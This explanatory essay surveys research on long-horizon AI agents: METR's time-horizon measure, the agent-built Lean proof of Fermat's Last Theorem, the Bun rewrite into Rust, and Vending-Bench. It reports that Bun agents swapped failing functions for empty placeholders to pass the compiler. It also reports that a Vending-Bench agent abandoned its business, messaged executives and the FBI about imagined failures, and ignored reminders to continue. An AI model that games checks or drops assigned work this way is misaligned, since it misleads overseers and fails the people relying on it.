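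Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately by giving models the plan. Each model got a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn it received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. If "apple" is 14 and "chair" is −30, the correct totals are 14 and then −16. The model didn't have to plan anything or remember any facts from its training.

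Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. But when they answered without reasoning, even the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which contradicts the formula's assumption that p is constant.

One possible cause was the growing length of the text, and another was the model's own earlier mistakes, which remained in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written. When all of these were correct, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the less accurate the models became. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, so a text full of mistakes may make another mistake more likely. Larger models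 handled long texts better but were just as susceptible to their own errors.

Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They worked out each turn without referring to their previous answers. Deleting the earlier turns helped models that didn't reason. A harness that clears failed attempts from the context window may therefore improve later answers as well as save space, at least for some models.

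In a final experiment, the models had to add up many numbers in a single answer. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could handle 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If p was constant, GPT-5 got about 99.99% of its steps right and Gemini about 99.81%. That difference of less than 0.2 percentage points let GPT-5 do 18 times as many additions. The models date from 2025, and adding numbers is much simpler than an agent's usual work. A model can also add numbers in any order, so the task may not require it to follow a long sequence.

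### Checking and repair

The formula pⁿ holds only if an error is permanent. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) spells out this condition: after an error, the agent stays in a state that leads to a wrong final result. Many real errors are not permanent, because someone can find and correct them.

Suppose an agent succeeds at 99% of its steps. It has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a failure. If a test after each step catches nine out of ten failures and never rejects good work, and the agent repeats each step until it passes, that number rises to about 687. The agent needs only about nine extra attempts per 1,000 steps.

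An agent can also repair an error later. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of introducing an error, and the agent has a 20% chance of fixing an existing error at each following step. In the long run, the work is free of errors 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01) ≈ 95% of the time, whether the task has 1,000 steps or 10,000. Without repair, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is 0.004%. Repair makes this difference because old errors disappear instead of accumulating, as with the cart that reads its position.

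Real agents gain less than these calculations suggest. In *OneDayAgent*, Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran the same model on 104 everyday tasks, such as preparing a report from attached files. Adding a final check, with repairs where needed, raised its average score from 0.771 to 0.804. Dividing the task into parts as well raised the score to 0.821 but increased the average time from 28 minutes to 54. With so few tasks, some of the difference could be luck.

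Feedback made a larger difference in *Seeing Is Not Planning* (2026), whose puzzles involve getting cars to their destinations without derailing them or letting them block each other. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 30.5% of the hard puzzles on the first attempt and 59.5% within five attempts, with feedback after each failure. GPT-6 Astra went from 19.5% to 39.5%. Some of this improvement may have come from the extra attempts rather than the feedback.

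The source of the feedback also matters. Chen and colleagues review research that found models do not reliably improve their reasoning when asked to correct it without outside information. A failed test or a derailed car gives the model information it didn't have when it made the mistake.

An agent also has to recognise that something has gone wrong. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 327 questions about a retail business and access to 1,665 software tools. The agents had to search for useful tools and use the result of one as the input to another. Unlike PlanBench, this test lets the agent see the result of each action before choosing the next. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77.06% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 51.90%.

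The researchers then disabled tools until only one route to the answer remained. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to about 30%, and to 11.36% when the remaining route was the longest. A tool that returned an error message did less harm than one that silently returned nonsense, such as "tuna" as the status of a refund. Agents often passed these false results to other tools. Telling an agent to keep looking after a wrong answer usually raised its accuracy by less than five percentage points.

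Even when no tools were disabled, agents rarely recovered after an unhelpful step. In most of its failed runs, GPT-5.4 made some progress, took such a step and never made progress again. For 78% of the unhelpful calls in failed runs, the agent had already found a tool that would have brought it closer to the answer.

Failed repairs also make a task longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, so a long run may be a sign of trouble. It also describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, only two of which changed anything outside the agent's own work. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person, and only the renaming could be undone.

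## What METR's time horizon measures

METR, a research nonprofit, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, not by how long an agent runs. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

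### From human times to a curve

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A short task might be looking up a fact, and a longer one might be training a program that sorts data into categories. Every task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience, on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. About four people usually try each task. An attempt fails if the person gives up, submits a wrong answer, or runs out of time after eight hours, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, a blogger's outline of METR's original paper. METR leaves out the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary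 average is 2.5 hours, so a single slow attempt counts for less. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

The model then attempts each task six times in a harness, without human help. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means getting a good mark without doing the task as intended. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

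log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success and t is the human time in minutes. The number α reflects the model's ability, and β measures how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely.

If α is 7 and β is 1, the right side is zero when log₂ t = 7, so the 50% horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. The model's predicted chance of success is 73% on a task half as long and 27% on one twice as long. The 80% horizon, where the odds of success are four to one, is about 49 minutes.

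A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone with a particular two-hour job can't tell from the horizon which group it belongs to.

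### Difficulty in human hours

METR's time horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes a person. People often read it as the length of time that an agent can act alone, which METR says is wrong. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent that worked five times as fast as a person would finish a task that takes a person 40 hours in eight hours.

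METR also doesn't count a series of short tasks as one long task. It describes solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems in a row as "a 1-hour task done 1000 times". A thousand people could each take one problem and finish within the hour. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Such a task does test replanning and keeping to a goal.

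METR's time horizon doesn't test temporal embedding, however. The tasks are self-contained, so little changes while the agent thinks, and a slow agent scores the same as a fast one if both finish within the limits. Feedback tends to be quick and clear, because an agent can run its code and read the error message. The agent's memory depends on the harness, which may be Codex, Claude Code or a simpler program. Nobody corrects the agent during a run.

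The human times also come from testers who know nothing about a project beyond the instructions. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. A professional who already knew the project would often be faster, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

### How the models outgrew the tasks

METR published its first results in March 2025. The time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Over that period, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

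In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 had measured human times. The eight-hour limit on human attempts probably explains part of this, and paying several engineers to spend days on the same problem is also expensive.

| Model | Horizon with the old tasks | Horizon with the new tasks | Confidence interval with the new tasks |
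|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

Time horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made the trend steeper. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, raising the implied growth from 4.6-fold to sevenfold a year. Most of the change came from the choice of tasks. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

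Even this collection soon became too easy. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, describes guessing in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March, METR already put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because METR needs enough tasks that a model fails to find the length at which it fails half the time, and few were left. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the enlarged collection "nearly saturated", and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

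On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". The new task collection includes some that would take people far longer and some that are more open-ended. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, so it grows about tenfold a year.

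If a working week is 40 hours, models passed Cotra's January guess before the end of the year. But most of the human times in the new collection are estimates that nobody has checked by timing someone doing the task. An expert who estimates that a task takes a week may be wrong by days in either direction.

METR has other evidence that the models are improving. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) evaluated it and judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR based this judgment mainly on a contest to speed up the training of a small language model and on information from Anthropic's staff.

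### Tasks without a clear mark

A program can check whether code runs, but it can't easily check whether a research idea is worth a year's work. This affects training as well as testing. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, has greatly improved models' coding and mathematics because computers can check the answers. It is harder to use when success is hard to define or takes months to confirm.

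METR therefore included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models rated philosophical arguments. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and models rated the arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

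The models are improving on these tasks too. METR rated the designs from a year earlier "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar". But there are few judgment tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short.

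Rating an argument can take a few minutes, so these results don't show that the models lack endurance. A model may rate arguments badly because it has no reliable sense of what makes an argument good. METR had already found signs of this on ordinary software tasks. Code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain, and agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when a program ran its tests.

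### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

In METR's formula, every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve, the same one for every model, and fitted its shape to the data.

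The curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A task that takes a person 25 minutes was hardly more difficult for the models than one that takes 3 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

To check that the flexible curve didn't just fit the noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. The curve predicted better than a straight-line formula on all 12 measures. The improvement came largely from models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models the two methods nearly agreed, so the flat stretch casts little doubt on recent horizons. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential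 growth either.

Nguyen and Fithian's analysis also gives each model an ability score that doesn't depend on translating difficulty into hours. After rescaling, these scores surprisingly matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the horizons from their own improved method did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of the models' ability on this collection of tasks, even where the hours are inaccurate.

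The label matters more as tasks get longer. METR's data stop at about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether the relation between task length and difficulty stays the same beyond that. If week-long and month-long tasks are about equally difficult for models, the horizon could jump from a week to a month with little real progress. If difficulty rises steeply there, the horizon could stall while models continue to improve.

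Another check concerned the human times, which METR treats as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some people fail. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, turning a 40-hour horizon into 92 hours or 17.

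The doubling time is more robust because a consistent error affects every model alike. If all the human times are twice what they should be, all the horizons are too, but they still take the same time to double. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests one possible cause, which the public data can't rule out, is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. The human times for hard tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows.

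### A constant rate of failure

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simpler curve for METR's data. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the pⁿ calculation for a chain of steps, with minutes in place of steps. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, it implies the following maximum task lengths at other success rates.

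| Chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 12.9 hours |
| 90% | 6.1 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes |

METR does not publish a 99% horizon to compare with the last row. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

If failure were a matter of chance, and equally likely on all tasks of the same length, an agent would rarely get the same result in six runs of the same task. The model predicts that an agent with GPT-5's horizon at the time would get six identical results on only 3% to 7% of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long. GPT-5 got six identical results on about two thirds of them. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the AI models. If runs were independent, their straight-line formula would give identical results for about 60% of all pairs of an AI model and a task,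 but the actual figure was 83%.

Ord's curve can still describe the average over many tasks, but much of the failure comes from particular tasks that a given model can't do at all, not just from occasional slips. This matters to anyone who runs an agent several times and keeps the best result. Six independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would succeed at least once 98% of the time. But if the model always fails on a third of the tasks, six attempts can't raise its success rate above two thirds.

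Ord also noticed that people's success rate fell more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. This may be because people are better than AI models at correcting their earlier mistakes, so an early error is less likely to make them fail the whole task.

### Work inside the companies

By late 2026, some companies had published figures on how well models handled their employees' work. On 18 November, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its staff than on the tasks in METR's original collection, which were easier and simpler to check. Google included similar information in the documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model.

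In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) compares these figures with forecasts that extend METR's trend. He uses the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. By Faisal's account of the article, this was about nine minutes inside Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Naam estimates that the same models would have horizons of roughly six hours and nine hours on METR's tasks, which is 41 and 33 times as long.

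Naam derived those longer horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score; METR did not measure them. The gap also depends on which models one compares. When Naam compares the company figures with an estimate for the best models available on 1 September, the ratios rise to 177 for Google and 133 for OpenAI. Comparing like with like is more informative and still shows a very large gap, of 33- or 41-fold.

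Naam concludes that METR's chart is "badly misleading" about what AI can do. This is a fair warning to anyone who thinks a six-hour horizon means AI can be trusted with six hours of office work. But METR itself expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, and a 41-fold difference is less than two orders of magnitude. The same model can succeed at a clearly specified six-hour programming task and fail at a ten-minute request that depends on what a colleague said last week. Some requests may also be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum.

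Naam's claim about growth is more damaging to the forecasts. Between June and October, the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly than METR's trend predicts. If the horizon grew at the same rate for every kind of work, a large gap would only mean a delay, since a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months increases 41-fold in about 19 months. If it grows more slowly for real work, the gap keeps widening, and we can't use the trend on METR's tasks to predict when models will be able to do a whole job. But four months at one company is a short record, and the kinds of work employees give a model may change as it gets better.

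Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six models on its own work, including the two with the highest scores on its index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This agrees with the company figures, but a time horizon counts partial reliability, while Epoch's standard is a threshold. A model can fall just short of that threshold and still save its users a lot of time.

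The company figures give little support to the view that intelligence requires pursuing a goal for weeks. An agent that often fails at ten-minute tasks isn't failing because it can't keep going. It may lack the history with colleagues that Mumford thinks an AI assistant would need. METR's trend also gives little support to those who regard endurance as separate from intelligence. They can't dismiss it as a series of better single answers, because each step in the long tasks depends on what earlier steps revealed. The trend also doesn't show that agents are ready for a world that changes while they work.

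To separate endurance from judgment, researchers would have to vary the length of a task and the clarity of its feedback independently. For example, they could compare a week of debugging with good tests, which is long but gives clear feedback, with deciding whether to publish a colleague's draft, which is short but gives unclear feedback. A model that did well only on the debugging would lack judgment, and one that did well only on the draft would lack endurance.

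## Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days formalising a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it in such detail that a computer can check every step. The checking gave the agents unusually clear feedback. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it down around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Bailey (2026) recounts in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* that people had already formalised proofs of other difficult results, such as the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack oranges.

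Feedback from human reviewers can be slow. Wiles first presented his proof in June 1993. According to Anthropic, mathematicians had been checking it for two months when one asked a question that exposed a critical gap. Wiles needed another year to close it.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing and checking proofs. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or something already proved. Lean treats a statement as a type, like "number" or "text" in other programming languages, and a proof as an object of that type, so checking a proof is like checking that nobody has entered a word where a number belongs. The command "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and a finished proof can't contain it.

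Such strict checking matters because one false step can ruin a proof, and this one has 29,511 intermediate theorems, or lemmas. If each had an independent 99.99% chance of being right, the chance of all being right would be only about 5%. With Lean, an agent that makes a mistake gets an error message and tries again. Once Lean has accepted a lemma, later agents can rely on it without rereading its proof.

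However, Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Jason Rute gives the example of a lemma that reads "1/2 < 1". Unless the author specifies otherwise, Lean treats these as whole numbers and rounds the division down, so the lemma only means that 0 is less than 1. If an intermediate theorem has a flaw like this, an agent will usually notice when it tries to use the theorem in another proof and fails. No later proof uses the final theorem, so a person has to read its statement, but that is only one line long.

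*What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) compared parts of the agents' work with the original papers. Some intermediate results were narrower than the published ones or used different definitions, but Asher found no mathematical error.

Lean itself can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made Lean appear to accept a tiny fake proof of the same theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. The agents' proof also passed nanoda, a separately written version of the kernel, which is unlikely to have the same bugs.

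### How the agents divided the work

The agents followed a 1995 account of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that Fermat's equation has a solution. One can use it to construct a particular elliptic curve, called the Frey curve.
2. Wiles's argument shows that this curve is modular. This means that a highly symmetric function, called a modular form, encodes how many solutions the curve's equation has in the remainder arithmetic of almost every prime number.
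3. Theorems by Barry Mazur and Kenneth Ribet then imply that there is a modular form of an especially simple kind, known as level 2.
4. No such form exists, so Fermat's equation has no solution.

Each step depends on research that nobody had fully formalised. The agents had to break each step into smaller theorems, and keep dividing those until a single agent could prove each one.

Their first attempts failed. They had some early success, but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who had started it, moved it to Prove2Me, a platform Peng had built with colleagues at Columbia University and elsewhere. Peng's Columbia laboratory, DAPLab (2026), describes the platform's key idea as "a unified tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs".

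*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the tree grows. Suppose an agent sees that theorem T would follow from two lemmas, A and B. The agent can submit a proof of T that assumes both, even if nobody has proved either. Lean checks the step from A and B to T, and the lemmas become open tasks. Another agent can then prove A without reading the proof of T. When both lemmas have proofs, the platform automatically marks T as proved, along with any theorem that was waiting only for T. Nobody can edit a statement after posting it, so later changes can't undermine a proof that depends on it.

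An agent with an empty context window could therefore look at the tree, find an open statement and start work. Every statement also had a plain-language description, which let agents search for existing results. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives an example from day 10, when one agent took over a step that another had expected to take weeks. It finished in two hours and 16 minutes, mostly because a proof it had written on Friday already contained the hard part.

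The agents didn't always find theorems that were already in the code. When Anthropic asked Claude to assess the finished code, Claude reported that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files matched a statement in another file word for word. One basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files.

### What the agents revised

The run began early on 7 August. The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the end of the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. They proved about 30,300 in total, or roughly 115 an hour, and the finished proof uses about 29,500 of them.

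When an agent fails to prove a statement, Lean's error messages don't show whether the statement is false or just difficult. Other agents therefore usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last morning, one reviewer approved a false lemma because it had argued through a case instead of computing it. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample before anyone had used the lemma in a proof. On day 9, the agents found a false statement at 10:10 a.m., corrected it, and finished the whole branch of the proof that contained it by 12:54 p.m.

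The agents also changed their planned proofs and time estimates. On day 3, an agent abandoned a planned proof after another pointed out that it relied on a false claim. On day 4, an agent noticed that a lemma labelled as a few days' work required Ribet's theorem, which had been estimated to take months. On the morning of day 5, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, but the agents completed it that evening. They were poor at predicting how long their work would take, which would be a serious weakness in a project with a deadline.

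At 10 p.m. on 17 August, Lean accepted the last open lemma. Within seconds, the platform marked the theorems that depended on it as proved, up to Fermat's Last Theorem. When someone on the team asked whether the whole theorem was now formalised, an agent replied that it was still "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The platform had checked each proof separately, and nobody had yet tested the complete chain. Over the next two days, the team recompiled every proof outside the platform and built them all as one project. The resulting proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

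### What people contributed

People wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the final theorem, and none of the mathematics. Peng occasionally told the agents what to prioritise, for instance to "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". An earlier version of Claude Code needed much more help. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, it completed many complex proof steps independently but still needed a human "project manager".

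Still, people solved the project's worst problem, which was that the agents lost track of their work, by moving the project to a new platform. The 11 days don't include the earlier failed attempts, which supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting automatically generated ones. The agents could also build on Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects on the same theorem.

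Kevin Buzzard leads one of those projects at Imperial College London, with £1 million of funding over five years. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he reports that he compiled the agents' code and confirmed that it checks out. The agents formalised the 1995 argument, while Buzzard is working on a more modern proof. The agents' main argument works only for prime exponents of 17 or more, but earlier formal proofs cover the smaller primes.

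Buzzard had promised his funder only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, so the agents went further than he had planned. But they did not add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib or create a document that helps people explore the modern proof, both of which he had also promised. Their code has no explanatory comments, and most of it would fail Mathlib's entry rules. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that the theorem's proof was right, and says that mathematically the new work "tells us essentially nothing". He is excited about it because it shows that AI may soon be able to check new research as mathematicians produce it.

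Lean could fully check whether the agents had met their goal, but it can't check whether a document helps someone understand a proof, so Buzzard's remaining aims are harder to delegate.

### Moving Bun to another language

Three months earlier, Claude agents had finished another 11-day project whose output could be checked automatically. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, owned by Anthropic since December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Bun's creator (Sumner, 2026), describes how the agents translated its 535,496 lines of code from Zig into Rust. Rust's compiler, which turns the code into a working program, rejects many of the memory errors that had caused Bun to crash. Bun's existing tests made more than a million checks and could run on either version because they were written in a third language.

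Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent translated each file. Two others, which saw the changes but not the translator's reasoning, looked for mistakes, and another corrected them. Up to 64 agents worked at once.

None of the first full translation worked. The compiler later reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents used as their task list. Once the program compiled, they worked from failing tests instead. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and on the eleventh day every test passed on all six platforms that Bun supports.

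Sumner intervened far more than Peng did, watching the agents for most of the 11 days and changing their instructions when something went wrong. About two minutes into the full translation, agents began to undo each other's changes. Later, when Sumner told them to make the code compile, they swapped the functions that caused errors for empty placeholders. The compiler accepted these because an empty function is valid code, so Sumner had to stop this by giving the reviewing agents a new rule. In Lean, the equivalent would be a proof containing "sorry", which Prove2Me rejects.

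Even the complete set of tests missed 19 errors that users or developers found later. For example, in the version of a program that users receive, Rust removes a certain kind of check along with any code inside it, while Zig keeps that code. One of these checks in Bun contained a necessary step, so the translated program worked for developers but could fail for users. The Rust version fixed 128 older bugs, and by July it was running inside Claude Code on what Willison (2026) describes as millions of devices.

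The translation used 690 million output tokens and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Such projects can take even longer, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how an estimate of nine months can turn into more than two years because people keep adding features to the old program while others rewrite it. The old program had little time to change in 11 days. An agent that works much faster than its world changes can therefore treat that world as almost static.

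### Did the agents pursue one goal for 11 days?

The Fermat agents produced about six billion output tokens, enough to fill a million-token context window 6,000 times. Each model call could take in only a tiny part of the work, yet the parts fitted together into a proof of one theorem. This is strong evidence that agents can pursue one goal across thousands of separate model calls if they share a good record.

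The Fermat project was a long task in METR's sense, even though many of its parts were short. METR wouldn't count a large number of separate short tasks as one long task, but the agents couldn't have handed out all 29,500 theorems at the start, because they didn't yet know what many of them would be. They often discovered what they needed only after a route had failed or a statement had turned out to be false.

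A better objection is that the platform made it very hard for the agents to lose track of the goal. The final theorem was at the top of the tree, nobody could edit it, and a lemma contributed to the proof only if it connected to the theorem. The failed attempts suggest that the agents depended heavily on this record, though they weren't a controlled experiment. Chen and colleagues also can't say how much of Prove2Me's success on other projects came from the platform and how much from newer models. The Fermat proof is therefore weak evidence about whether a model would stick to a goal that it could reinterpret or quietly replace.

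But people use records too. The plan for just the first phase of Buzzard's project is 86 pages long, and his team is still pursuing a goal even though it has to look things up. It seems fair to judge the agents by the same standard and credit the whole system, including the platform, with keeping to its goal.

The project was much easier than most long tasks in other ways. A lemma that the agents proved on day 2 was still true on day 11, and the platform kept the same versions of Lean and Mathlib throughout. When the finished proof was later moved to newer versions, 26% of its files changed and 19% needed individual repairs. If such updates had arrived during the run, the agents would have had to maintain old proofs while writing new ones.

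Mistakes also did little harm. Lean rejected a faulty proof before any other proof could depend on it, so the agent lost only the time and tokens it had used. By contrast, a business that orders the wrong stock may not get its money back.

The project clearly demonstrates two of the five abilities involved in acting over time, using feedback and revising plans. It also demonstrates keeping a goal, with the help of the shared record. Later agents could use what earlier ones had proved, but this is learning only in a limited sense, because the new knowledge was in files rather than in the model's weights. The project doesn't test acting in real time, because Lean would have accepted the same proof if the agents had worked a hundred times more slowly and taken about three years.

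## Running a business for a simulated year

A shop needs continuing attention, unlike a proved lemma, because its stock sells out and has to be replaced. Researchers have built simulated businesses to test whether agents can keep a business stocked and running for months at a time. *AutoVend* (2026), one of the newest, lists earlier simulations of online shops, a supermarket and vending machines.

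### Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives agents a business to run in which every task is easy. If an agent fails at simple work it has already done many times, the cause is more likely to be the length of the job than its difficulty.

The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day to operate one vending machine. It can search the web, email wholesalers, and check its balance and its storage room. A second agent, which stands in for a human helper, fills the machine, sets the prices and collects the cash. The main agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can keep notes in three kinds of database. Each action moves the clock forward five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

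The score is the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. Each model had five runs. One person, who knew nothing about the test beforehand, did the same job for five hours.

| | Average score | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Sonnet beat the person on average, but it lost money in two of its five runs. In its shortest run, a supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the agent assumed that the goods had already arrived. It told its helper to fill the machine, and the helper reported errors because the storage room was empty. Deliveries could come later in the day, so the agent only had to wait. Instead, it searched for a support team that didn't exist. It also wrongly believed that ten days without sales would end the business.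 It wrote to the company's executives about a "critical system failure" and then announced that it was closing down.

When its account continued to be charged the $2 fee, the agent reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. The harness repeatedly sent reminders to continue the mission. The agent replied that the business was dead, then that it was impossible under the laws of physics, and finally sent empty messages. By its own count, it had lost $24 to the fees, so it still had $476 to buy stock.

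Other models made the same mistake about deliveries but reacted differently. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing tool calls instead of making them. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after hundreds of useless messages, when it inferred from the date of an email that its goods had arrived after it tried to stock them, and it began selling again.

Backlund and Petersson's data don't show whether the agents failed because their memory filled up. For each of nine models, they compared the average day on which its 30,000-token memory filled up with the average day on which it stopped selling. The correlation was only 0.167, but it rises to 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25, before its memory filled up on day 111. Even a high correlation wouldn't show that a full memory causes failure, since a model that gets through more days per message will reach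 both points later.

A full context window can't be the whole reason the models stopped selling. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context window was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its own filled up. When Backlund and Petersson varied the size of GPT-4o mini's context window, the versions with larger windows did worse.

### Vending-Bench 2

*Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded, keeps the $500 starting balance and the $2 daily fee but makes the business harder to run. Some suppliers overcharge or try to change a deal after agreeing to it, and even honest ones expect the agent to haggle. Deliveries come late, trusted suppliers go out of business and customers demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders. A run lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score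 is the final bank balance. Because of these changes, scores from the two versions are not comparable.

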